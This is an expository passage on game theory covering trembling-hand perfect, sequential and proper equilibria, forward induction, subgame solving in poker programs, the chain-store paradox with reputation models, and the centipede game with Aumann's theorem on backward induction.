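In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 drops, Player 2 plans to pass and Player 3 chooses left. If Player 2 did get to move, dropping would give 4 and passing only 1, because Player 3 chooses left. Player 2 never moves, however, so planning to pass does not lower Player 2's payoff. Subgame perfection does not rule out the plan, because Player 2's node is followed by only one of Player 3's two nodes and so does not start a subgame. Checking for dominated strategies would have been enough to reject R in Slantchev's game, but it does not rule out this plan, because passing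 is better for Player 2 if Player 3 chooses right.

Selten's remedy was to suppose that every player might make any possible mistake with a very small probability. He represented these mistakes with a sequence of behaviour strategy profiles that converges to the equilibrium, where each profile gives every action a positive probability. The equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one such sequence, every action it prescribes is a best response to every profile in the sequence.

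The equilibrium in which Player 1 drops fails this test. If Player 1 passes by mistake even once in a thousand games, Player 2 sometimes has to move and gains almost 3 by dropping. In another equilibrium, Players 1 and 2 both pass and Player 3 plans to choose right, but moves only after a mistake. Suppose Player 1 drops by mistake with probability 0.001 and Player 2 with probability 0.003. Left is then worth 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 to Player 3, and right is worth about 0.003. Right remains better if both probabilities shrink in proportion, so this equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect. It would fail if the definition required Player 1's mistakes to be as common as Player 2's, but the definition requires only one suitable sequence of mistake probabilities.

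In Slantchev's game, no sequence can support R. If Player 1 chooses U with probability *x* and M with probability *y*, Player 2's expected payoff is *x* + *y* higher from L than from R. Any chance of a mistake therefore makes L the only best response, so Player 2 must plan L and Player 1 must choose U.

### Beliefs at every information set

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, reached a similar result by making the players' beliefs part of the equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium consists of the players' behaviour strategies together with a belief for each information set, which gives the probability of being at each of its nodes. It has to meet two conditions:

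- **Sequential rationality:** at every information set, the player's strategy is the best one from there on, given the player's belief and the others' strategies.
- **Consistency:** the beliefs are the limit of the beliefs that would follow from strategies in which every action has a positive probability, as those strategies converge to the equilibrium.

In Slantchev's game, let *p* be the probability that Player 2 assigns to U after seeing that Player 1 did not stop. L is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*, and R is worth 1 − *p*. L is better for every *p*, so sequential rationality alone rules out (stop, R). In the horse, the best choice depends on beliefs. Player 3 is willing to choose right only if they think the probability that Player 1 was the one who dropped is at most one third.

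Where play may reach an information set, the beliefs come from Bayes' rule. If Player 1 chooses U with probability *x* and M with probability *y*, then *p* = *x*/(*x* + *y*). When Player 1 is certain to stop, this becomes 0/0, and the rule gives no answer. Consistency fills part of this gap, and another of Slantchev's examples shows why something has to. Player 1 can stay out, which gives payoffs of 2, 0 and 0, or go in. Player 2 then chooses up or down, and Player 3 chooses left or right without seeing Player 2's choice:

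| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |
| **Down** | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |

Suppose Player 1 stays out, Player 2 plans up and Player 3 plans left, even though left is sensible for Player 3 only after down. If players could believe anything at an information set that play never reaches, Player 3 could justify left by believing that Player 2 had chosen down. Now suppose Player 1 goes in by mistake with probability *e* and Player 2 chooses down by mistake with probability *f*. Player 3's belief in down is *ef*/*e* = *f*, because the probability of Player 1's mistake cancels out. As *f* shrinks to zero, so does the belief. Player 3 must therefore choose right, and Player 1 goes in.

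Subgame perfection also rejects this equilibrium, because a subgame starts once Player 1 has gone in. Without a rule for beliefs off the equilibrium path, the new concept would therefore allow plans that subgame perfection excludes.

Consistency has been harder to justify than sequential rationality. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player could always explain consistent beliefs by a single conjecture about the other players' strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that this is false. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, later work by Kohlberg and Philip Reny gave consistency a firmer basis by deriving it from the idea that watching one play of a game would not change what people expect in an identical situation.

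### How the concepts fit together

Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, every sequential equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. None of these statements holds in reverse. Sequential and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium can differ even with one player. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example adapted from Kohlberg and Mertens. The player can stay out and get 1, or go in and then choose a good move worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. Going in and choosing the good move is sequentially rational. But a player who might make a mistake at the second decision expects slightly less than 1 from going in, so only staying out is trembling-hand perfect.

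| Equilibrium | Nash | Subgame-perfect | Sequential | Trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry game: (stay out, fight) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slantchev's game: (stop, R) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One-player game: (in, good) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row depends on a tie. If the good move were worth 1.01, going in would pass the trembling-hand test and staying out would fail both tests. Kreps and Wilson, and later Lawrence Blume and William Zame, showed that sequential and trembling-hand perfect strategies are the same in any tree, except for rare combinations of payoffs like this one.

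Still, it is debatable whether players should worry about their own future mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which two people want the same decision and vote on who should make it. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks who decides. Voting for yourself and then deciding correctly is never worse than voting for the other, and it is better if the other might blunder. Yet in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, at least one of them is certain to vote for the other, because a player who is at least as likely to blunder as the other would rather not be in charge.

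Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) avoids this by having players allow for everyone's mistakes except their own future ones. Mertens thought it "far superior" to Selten's version. But Blume and Meier's *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) questions why, if mistakes are possible at all, a player would risk making one later when the best payoff is available immediately.

None of these repairs removes the dependence on the drawing. In another game from Hillas and Kohlberg, Player 1 can stop or choose M or B, and Player 2 cannot tell M from B:

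| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **M** | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

If Player 1 chooses among stopping, M and B in a single move, (stop, L) is a sequential equilibrium. Player 2 believes that if Player 1 did not stop, Player 1 probably chose B, and L is the best response to B. But if Player 1 first decides whether to stop, M is always better than B in the subgame that follows. Player 2 must then expect M and choose R, so Player 1 continues and gets 4. The one-step tree allows (stop, L) because Player 2 can believe that Player 1 chose B by mistake, even though M is always better for Player 1.

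### Forward induction

Player 2 could instead ask what Player 1 was trying to achieve. Kohlberg and Mertens developed this idea, which game theorists call forward induction, in a 1986 paper. In their example, Player 1 can stop, with payoffs of 2 and 5, or go on to a simultaneous game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Backward induction starts with the simultaneous game, where (D, R) is an equilibrium worth 1 to Player 1. If the players expect (D, R), Player 1 should stop. This plan is subgame-perfect. It is also trembling-hand perfect, because neither player would change their move in the simultaneous game if the other made only rare mistakes.

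But suppose Player 1 continues. Player 1 has given up a guaranteed payoff of 2, and D yields at most 1, so Player 1 must intend to play U. Player 2 should therefore choose L. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to reason this way, Player 1 continues and gets 4, so stopping no longer looks sensible.

Selten's trembles treat Player 1's unexpected move as a slip that gives Player 2 no information about Player 1's next move, while forward induction treats it as a deliberate choice. Harsanyi and Selten rejected forward induction in their 1988 book, insisting that the solution of a subgame should not depend on the rest of the game. The case for forward induction is strong here only if Player 2 is confident that Player 1 is rational and knows the payoffs. If Player 2 thinks slips are common, there is less reason to abandon R.

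Hillas and Kohlberg found that redrawing the tree can make the two arguments lead to the same conclusion. In the redrawn tree, Player 1 has one more option after going on, a lottery that leads to the payoffs from stopping with probability 3/4 and to the payoffs from U with probability 1/4. This adds nothing new, because Player 1 could already produce the lottery by randomising. Its expected payoff to Player 1 is 2.5 against L and 1.5 against R, both higher than the payoffs from D. Once D is ruled out, L is always better for Player 2, so the subgame's only equilibrium is (U, L). Backward induction now gives the answer that forward induction gave in the original tree. Anyone who accepts backward induction and thinks such redrawings should not change the solution therefore has to reject the plan to stop.

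Forward induction doesn't help when the first move could have several good explanations. In the earlier example in which the newcomer and the store each stock groceries or clothes, staying out was worth 1 to the newcomer, and the two pure equilibria after entry were worth 3 and 2. Either equilibrium justified entry, so entering did not reveal what the newcomer would stock. If staying out had been worth 2.5, only stocking groceries could have justified entry.

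Van Damme proposed a stronger rule in 1989. If exactly one equilibrium of the subgame gives Player 1 more than stopping does, Player 2 should expect that equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg doubt this rule when two different moves might each have given Player 1 more than stopping, because Player 2 may then reasonably be unsure which one Player 1 intended.

### Why poker cannot be solved piece by piece

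In chess, every position starts a subgame, so a program can look for the best move without asking how the players got there. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) explains that the solutions of the separate parts then fit together into a solution of the whole game. Poker players do not see each other's cards, so each decision covers one node for every hand the opponent might hold. The value of a bet depends on how likely each hand is, which depends on how the opponent would have played each hand earlier. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, fewer than checkers, but it was still unsolved in 2013, six years after checkers was solved. Burch, Johanson, Bowling and Oskari Tammelin essentially solved it in 2015.

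Poker researchers use "subgame" in a wider sense than Selten did. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use it for any connected part of the tree that divides no information set, so it can start at many nodes. Such a subgame may not be solvable on its own. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that the best strategy in it can depend on parts of the tree that play has not reached.

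Suppose Player 1 gets an ace or a king with equal probability and can sell the card to Player 2 or keep it. If Player 1 keeps it, Player 2 guesses which card it is, winning 1 from Player 1 if the guess is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. An ace sells for 0.6 and a king for −0.6, so Player 1 has to pay to get rid of a king. Player 2 should then guess "king" 80 per cent of the time. Keeping an ace is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to Player 1, and keeping a king is worth −0.6, so Player 1 cannot gain by keeping either card. If Player 2 guessed "king" more often, Player 1 would profit by keeping aces, and if less often, by keeping kings. If the two prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess "ace" 80 per cent of the time, although nothing in the guessing part of the tree has changed.

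Poker programs deal with this by first computing a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solving parts of the game in more detail as play reaches them. The simplest method, which researchers call "unsafe" solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far and use it to calculate the probability of each hidden hand. In matching pennies, for example, if a program assumes that its opponent shows heads half the time, every choice is a best response, so the program can "solve" its own move by always showing heads. An opponent who notices will win every time.

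Safe methods change the part of the game being solved before solving it. For each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or leave with the amount that the hand could earn against the blueprint. The program searches this altered game, called a gadget game, for a strategy that gives the opponent no more than that amount with any hand. The new strategy is then never easier to exploit than the blueprint.

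This construction brings back the problem of bad plans at points that play never reaches. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, use a version of matching pennies in which the program gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −1 for forfeiting. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise shows heads. In one common type of gadget game, the opponent gains nothing by playing on against the blueprint, so always leaving is a best response. The program then never has to move, and keeping the blueprint is part of a Nash equilibrium, even though forfeiting is worse than showing either side. In the real game the opponent cannot leave, and the program still forfeits half the time.

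Kubíček and colleagues apply Selten's trembles only to the opponent's choice to play on, requiring it to have a small probability for every hand. They tested the method on small versions of poker, liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel. Compared with ordinary solutions of the gadget game, it sometimes more than halved the amount a perfect opponent could win. One version, which used the blueprint to estimate which hands were likely, performed about as well as unsafe solving while remaining safe.

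Some of the best-known results in the field come from solving parts of the game during play. Brown and Sandholm repeated this process as each hand progressed, and their techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Dark chess has a more complicated information structure. Players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and the set of positions that both sides know to be possible is far too large to list. Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, developed a method that examines only some of these positions and used it to build the first strong dark chess program. Their later program, Obscuro, reached superhuman strength in 2025.

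### Computing refined equilibria

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Ganzfried lists algorithms that find refined equilibria in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. Such algorithms have existed for sequential equilibrium since 2006, for quasi-perfect equilibrium since 2010 and for Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium since 2017.

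Myerson's proper equilibrium, in which more damaging mistakes are much rarer, is harder to compute because its definition ranks every complete plan, and a player with 30 separate yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion plans. Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen found a fast algorithm for zero-sum games in 2008, but the general case remained open. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) settled it in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, proving that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For the player with 30 decisions, their method ranks the 30 possible mistakes by how much they reduce the player's payoff, without listing the plans. Hou, Cao and Dang (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, independently found a related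 way to avoid listing the plans. They use it to compute proper equilibria for any number of players by following a smooth path of equilibria through a series of altered games.

Ganzfried's own algorithm, from November 2026, finds a version of proper equilibrium that ranks the actions at each information set separately, again for two players with opposed interests. It must handle the same 0/0 that makes beliefs difficult. In the one-player tree, the probability of going in and the probability of going in and then choosing the good move both shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer, so their separate limits don't show what the player would do after going in. The algorithm takes the limit of their ratio, which is 1, so the player would choose the good move.

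These results concern finding a refined equilibrium, but checking a proposed one can be much harder. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that deciding whether given strategies are trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard, even when three players always receive the same payoff. Simulating small mistakes is not a reliable way to check either. In some three-player games, strategies that pass the test with mistakes of probability 1/2^(2ⁿ), where *n* reflects the size of the game, are still far from any exact trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

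## The chain-store paradox and reputation

Few people object to Selten's solution of the entry game with one town, but with twenty towns even Selten did not want to follow the theory. *The Chain Store Paradox*, which he circulated in 1974 and published in 1978, calls this a "disturbing disagreement" between game-theoretic reasoning and plausible behaviour.

Each town has one newcomer. The newcomers decide in turn whether to enter, starting in town 1, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are those of the entry game. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. Both get 2 after peaceful entry and 0 after a price war. The store wants the highest total payoff over all twenty towns.

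### Twenty towns solved backwards

In town 20 the store has no later newcomers to deter, so it does better to accommodate, whatever has happened before. Newcomer 20 therefore enters. In town 19 a price war would cost the store 2 and could not keep newcomer 20 out, so the store accommodates there too, and newcomer 19 enters. The same argument applies to town 18 and every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all twenty newcomers enter, the store never fights, and it earns 20 × 2 = 40.

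The store would earn 100 if everyone stayed out. It loses 2 by fighting a price war and gains 3 from each newcomer who stays out, so a fight that keeps out even one later newcomer raises its total profit. Trockel imagines a store that fights the first seven newcomers and scares off the next nine. It earns nothing in the first seven towns and 45 in the next nine, which is already more than 40 with four towns left.

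The induction rules this out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the induction applies even after the store has fought every earlier newcomer. Newcomer 20 may have watched nineteen price wars, but they do not change the store's payoffs in town 20, so newcomer 20 should still expect the store not to fight.

Uncertainty about the number of towns does not make the store's threat to fight credible if all the players know an upper limit. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, explains that such a game still behaves like a finite one, because the time remaining shrinks to zero. With no limit, there is no last town from which to start the backward induction. Suppose there is an endless series of potential newcomers, who stay out until the store accommodates one of them. If one enters anyway, fighting gives the store 0 now and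 5 in every later period, while accommodating gives it 2 in every period, starting now. With a discount factor *d*, fighting is at least as good when 5*d* ≥ 2, so the threat is credible if *d* is at least 0.4.

### Selten's verdict

Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote Selten's view of his own result. In the store's position, he would fight early newcomers to deter later ones, and he had the impression that most people would do the same. In his experience, people with mathematical training recognise that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". The conflict is between a valid argument and the judgement of people who understand it, not within the theory itself.

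Selten first considered whether the payoffs might be incomplete. He thought that satisfactions arising in the course of play could explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length, but he found this kind of explanation less satisfactory for the chain store. He concluded that a theory of human behaviour had to allow for limited rationality, and he proposed that people make decisions at three levels:

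- **Routine:** they do what has worked in similar situations, without much thought.
- **Imagination:** they picture how events might unfold after each choice.
- **Reasoning:** they work out the best choice from explicit assumptions.

According to the encyclopedia article *Chainstore paradox*, Selten held that people also have to choose which level to rely on, and that they make this choice by routine. A store owner could therefore follow the induction at the level of reasoning but still act on a vivid mental image of newcomers seeing a price war and staying away. Relying on reasoning is not always wise, since its assumptions may be wrong. Selten's account explains why someone might understand the induction and ignore it, but it does not predict precisely when the owner would stop fighting.

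### A small doubt about the store

In 1982 two pairs of economists published a different answer in the same issue of a journal. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts kept the players fully rational but made the newcomers slightly unsure what kind of store they faced. (Rosenthal had already suggested that newcomers might be unsure how the store would choose.)

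Suppose the store is either ordinary, with the payoffs of the entry game, or a fighter, which always fights. A fighter does so either because it gains from price wars, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, or because it follows a fixed rule, as in Milgrom and Roberts's. As in Harsanyi's method, a chance move that only the store sees decides which kind it is. Let *p* be the probability that newcomers currently assign to the store being a fighter.

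In the last town, an ordinary store accommodates and a fighter fights. Entering is worth 2(1 − *p*) to the newcomer and staying out is worth 1, so the newcomer stays out if *p* is at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 the two choices are equally good.)

Suppose two towns are left. If *p* is above 1/2, an ordinary store would fight the first newcomer. Both kinds of store would then fight, so a price war would leave the second newcomer's belief unchanged and above 1/2. The second newcomer would stay out, and the store would lose 2 in the first town and gain 3 in the second.

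If *p* is below 1/2, an ordinary store can neither always fight nor always accommodate in equilibrium. If the newcomers expected it to accommodate, a price war would convince the second newcomer that the store was a fighter. An ordinary store would then get 0 + 5 by fighting and only 2 + 2 by accommodating. But if they expected it to fight, the second newcomer would learn nothing from a price war and would enter anyway, so fighting would only lose the store 2.

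An ordinary store must therefore fight with some probability *f* between 0 and 1. It will randomise only if fighting and accommodating are equally good, which requires the second newcomer to be undecided after a fight. The second newcomer's belief must then be exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule,

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 1/2,

which gives *f* = *p*/(1 − *p*). After a fight, the second newcomer stays out with probability 2/3. The store's expected gain is then 3 × 2/3 = 2, exactly the cost of the fight.

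The first newcomer does not know which kind of store will respond, so it expects a fight with total probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* = 2*p*. Entering is therefore worth 2(1 − 2*p*), and the newcomer stays out if *p* is at least 1/4. This threshold is lower than in the last town because an ordinary store may now imitate a fighter.

With three towns left, a fight has to raise the next newcomer's belief to 1/4. The belief after a fight equals *p* divided by the total probability of a fight, so that probability must be 4*p*. The newcomer stays out if 4*p* is at least 1/2, which means that *p* is at least 1/8. Each further town halves the threshold again:

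| Towns left, including this one | The newcomer stays out if *p* is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 1/64 |
| 7 | 1/128 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 |

Suppose the newcomers start with a belief of 1 in 100. This is above newcomer 14's threshold of 1/128 but below newcomer 15's threshold of 1/64, so the first 14 stay out and newcomer 15 enters. An ordinary store then fights with a probability of about 0.31. If it accommodates, everyone knows it is ordinary and the last five newcomers enter. If it fights, the belief rises to 1/32, and newcomer 16 is indifferent between entering and staying out.

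An ordinary store earns 14 × 5 = 70 in the first 14 towns and expects 12 from the last six, for a total of 82. That total is more than twice what it gets in Selten's equilibrium, and the store earns most of the 82 without fighting anyone. Even if the starting belief is only 1 in 1,000, the first 11 newcomers stay out. The first newcomer enters only if the belief is below about 1 in a million.

Even less doubt is enough to deter newcomers with more to lose. If a price war would cost them 100, as in the earlier example, they stay out of a single town when the probability of a fight is at least 1/102. A starting belief of 1 in 100 is then enough to keep out all twenty.

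### Why the threat is now credible

In Selten's game, fighting always lowers the store's total payoff by 2 because it has no effect on later towns. In the new game, accommodating reveals that the store is ordinary. Consider what happens if newcomer 1 enters by mistake when the starting belief is 1 in 100. If an ordinary store accommodates, all the later newcomers enter and it gets 40 in total. If it fights, it gets nothing in town 1, but newcomers 2 to 14 stay out. It then gets 13 × 5 from those towns and 12 from the rest, for a total of 77, so an ordinary store would carry out its threat to fight.

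Selten's induction is still correct when *p* is exactly zero. Kreps and Wilson analyzed a different game, in which *p* is positive. As the number of towns grows, an ordinary store's average payoff per town approaches 5 in their game, even if *p* is tiny, but stays at 2 in Selten's.

Subgame perfection is also a weaker test in the new game. Newcomers cannot tell the two kinds of store apart, so the store's decisions start subgames only in the last town. Kreps and Wilson therefore looked for sequential equilibria, which also specify what players believe. Some of these equilibria rest on odd beliefs. For example, if *p* is 2/3 and there are two towns, both kinds of store accommodate the first newcomer in one equilibrium because the second newcomer would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never make the store seem less likely to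 be a fighter. The equilibrium outcome is then unique, except at borderline starting beliefs.

Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that deterrence can work even if every newcomer knows that the store is ordinary, provided that this is not common knowledge. Each newcomer may then fear that the store will fight to deter others who might not know this. Selten's induction requires the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, which Kreps and Wilson call a very strong assumption for any real situation.

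However, the store must care enough about the future. A fight costs 2 now and can gain at most 3 in each later town. If the store's discount factor is below 0.4, those gains together are worth less than 2, so an ordinary store accommodates the first newcomer who enters, however many towns remain.

The result also changes the advice on commitment. Dixit and Spence asked how an established firm could make fighting profitable after entry, for example by building capacity in advance. Kreps and Wilson suggest that a firm with many markets may only need to make fighting possible and lead newcomers to think that fighting is somewhat more likely to be profitable.

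### When both sides have a reputation

So far each newcomer has decided only once. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival that can enter repeatedly and may be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the store fights. An ordinary rival now has a reason to seem tough by staying in a price war, and an ordinary store has a reason to keep fighting, because each hopes the other will give in first.

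Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which either side can give in at any moment. Suppose each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is tough. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's formulas imply that the rival gives up at once with probability about 0.54. The store has the advantage because winning is worth more to it relative to the cost of fighting. If the rival enters, both fight, and each grows more convinced that the other is tough. An ordinary player on either side will have given in before the last tenth of the period.

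Milgrom and Roberts think this model closely resembles an American coffee war. Fierce price wars broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's brand into eastern markets where Maxwell House was established. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. They also mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century. They admit it is hard to tell whether such price cuts were meant to deter later entrants, so these cases do not establish the theory, though they are consistent with it.

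### Choosing the doubt

The reputation models assume a particular kind of doubt, and an equally small doubt of another kind can lead to a quite different outcome. Suppose the newcomers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the store fights only in odd-numbered towns. An ordinary store can imitate such a store by fighting in odd towns and accommodating in even ones. The ten odd towns then work like a ten-town version of the game. The newcomers in towns 1, 3, 5 and 7 stay out, while every newcomer in an even town enters.

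Reputation also matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a 1982 model by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson in which a few players can only play tit-for-tat. Many others pretend to be like them, which can sustain cooperation for much of a game of fixed length. A small doubt about an opponent's type helps both players here, whereas in the chain-store game it protects a monopoly.

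Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any result by choosing the doubt cleverly. On how to choose the right doubt, they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Fudenberg and Maskin proved in their 1986 paper on repeated games that, in a long enough finite game, a suitable small doubt can support roughly any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows.

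The theory therefore needs evidence about what newcomers consider possible. Milgrom and Roberts argue that a firm thinking of entering an industry with a century of price wars would at least consider that it might face one too. This makes a doubt about fighting easier to defend than a doubt about odd-numbered towns, but it does not show how large the doubt is. Selten's assumption that there is no doubt of any kind also needs defending.

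The reason a store would be a fighter also matters. Milgrom and Roberts mention that it might have committed itself in advance, perhaps by giving its managers a contract that rewards fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, examined whether a rational store would choose such a commitment. In their model, the store has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for every town, and the newcomers receive an almost always accurate report of the plan. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, every newcomer enters and the store never fights.

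Their proof starts with a plan that the newcomers cannot see. Suppose the plan includes at least one fight, and consider the last town with a fight. This fight cannot deter anyone later, so the committed store would include it only if it were sure to keep that town's newcomer out. But then an ordinary store would copy the plan in all the earlier towns to get the same benefit, and the newcomer would have learned nothing about which kind of store it faced. It would still think the store was probably ordinary, expect an ordinary store to accommodate, and enter. This contradicts the assumption that the fight keeps the newcomer out.

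A slightly inaccurate report changes nothing, because the newcomers dismiss any unexpected report as an error, as the follower does in Bagwell's example.

This result does not apply to a store whose owner enjoys fighting, since such an owner never chose to be a fighter. The result also depends on excluding random plans. Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that allowing them might bring back an equilibrium in which commitment works, as it does in Bagwell's game. Still, anyone who explains the newcomers' doubt with secret contracts or imperfectly visible commitments has to show why a store would make them.

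### Trockel's redrawn tree

Trockel agreed that uncertainty about payoffs is often realistic, but he wanted a solution that kept Selten's story and left the payoffs common knowledge. He changed the game in each town so that the store first decides whether it would fight, and the newcomer then decides whether to enter without seeing the store's choice. He argued that this makes no difference to the store. Its decision matters only if the newcomer enters, so it can decide in advance as though entry were certain.

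In the redrawn tree, (stay out, fight) is a sequential equilibrium even with one town. The newcomer stays out because it believes the store has chosen to fight, and the store then gets 5 whatever it has chosen. Trockel did not find this convincing for a single town, but with twenty, past fights can help newcomers work out which of several equilibria the store is playing. After seven price wars, newcomer 8 can expect another while still believing that the store is rational and has the payoffs everyone thinks it has. Once newcomers reason this way, even the first seven do better to stay out.

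Trockel's redrawn tree removes the point where Selten's store would reconsider whether to fight. In his two-town example, the second newcomer stays out because the store has already decided to fight in the last town, even though fighting there cannot deter anyone. Trockel's argument for making the decision earlier also counts against this plan, because a store that decides as though entry were certain would accommodate in the last town. He concedes that entry followed by accommodation is still the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in his version.

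## Does rationality require backward induction?

Selten accepted backward induction as valid reasoning but did not want to act on it. Other critics asked whether rational players have to reason this way. Much of their argument concerns a game that Rosenthal published in 1981, called the centipede game because its tree looks like a long body with many short legs.

### A game that stops at once

Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. With the payoffs that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses, a game of four moves has this tree, with Ann's payoff first:

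```
Ann ── passes ── Bob ── passes ── Ann ── passes ── Bob ── passes ── 6, 5
 │                │                │                │
stops            stops            stops            stops
 │                │                │                │
2, 1             1, 4             4, 3             3, 6
```

A player who passes loses 1 if the other stops at the next move. But if both pass, each can then get 2 more than before.

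At move 4, Bob gets 6 by stopping and 5 by passing, so he stops. At move 3, Ann therefore gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so she stops too. At move 2, Bob would then get 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so he stops, which leaves Ann with 2 by stopping at move 1 and 1 by passing. Ann therefore stops at once, although passing throughout would have given her 6 and Bob 5, instead of 2 and 1. In a game of 100 moves, passing throughout would give them 102 and 101, and Ann would still stop at once.

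The entry game has a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect, in which the newcomer stays out. In the centipede game, Rosenthal points out, Ann stops at her first move in every Nash equilibrium, so dropping subgame perfection does not change the outcome. If the players expected the game to stop at a later move, whoever moved just before that would gain 1 by stopping then instead. The critics therefore question what rational players can know about each other.

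### The trouble with an unexpected pass

Suppose, to shorten the argument, that Bob has to stop at move 4, so Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 6 if she passes at move 3. The induction then needs only a few assumptions:

1. Ann is rational, so she would stop at move 3.
2. Bob is rational and knows that Ann is rational, so he would stop at move 2.
3. Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is rational, so she stops at move 1.

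These assumptions do not conflict. If Ann passed at move 1, Bob could suppose that she doubted his rationality, because the assumptions do not require him to know what she knows about him. He would still expect her to stop at move 3.

Suppose Bob also knows that the third assumption is true. He then knows before the game starts that Ann will stop at once, so if she passes, he has to give up one of his beliefs. He could conclude that Ann made a mistake, that she doubts he is rational, or that she doubts he expects her to choose well at her next move. Pacuit and Roy set out these options in lecture slides on a similar game.

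The explanation Bob chooses affects what he should do. If he thinks Ann is careless, she may also pass at move 3, which would give him 6. If the probability of this is *s*, passing at move 2 is better for him when

6*s* + 3(1 − *s*) > 4,

which means that *s* is above 1/3. Ann can anticipate this. If she thinks Bob will pass at move 2 with probability *r*, and she plans to stop at move 3, passing is better for her when

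4*r* + (1 − *r*) > 2,

so *r* also has to be above 1/3. A rational Ann might therefore pass because she expects Bob to doubt her rationality once she has passed. The induction seems to rule this out only by assuming that Bob would keep his view of Ann after seeing evidence against it.

Binmore questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a similar argument in 1989 about the prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates two forms of the objection. Cristina Bicchieri, Philip Reny and Kaushik Basu argued that common knowledge of rationality becomes incoherent at points that rational players would not reach. Reny concluded that it can hold throughout a game only in trivial cases, where the backward-induction path passes through every decision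 point. The other critics, including Binmore, accept that players can start with common knowledge of rationality but deny that it settles what the players would do after an unexpected move.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann replied in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) with a theorem that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games of perfect information. Apt and Simon state the theorem for games without ties that would give backward induction more than one answer.

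The answer depends on what "rationality" means. In Aumann's model, each possible state of the world specifies every player's complete strategy and what every player knows before the game starts. A player is rational at a decision point if they do not know of another strategy that would give them a higher payoff from that point on. Aumann requires players to be rational at all their decision points, including those that everyone knows play will not reach.

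The proof then follows the usual induction. Bob's strategy must include stopping at move 4, because passing there would give him less, whatever he knew. Ann knows that Bob is rational, so she knows that his strategy includes stopping there. If her own strategy included passing at move 3, she would know of a better one from that point on. Bob knows all this, so his strategy must include stopping at move 2, and Ann must stop at move 1. Nobody in this argument is surprised, because Aumann judges every instruction by what the players know before the game.

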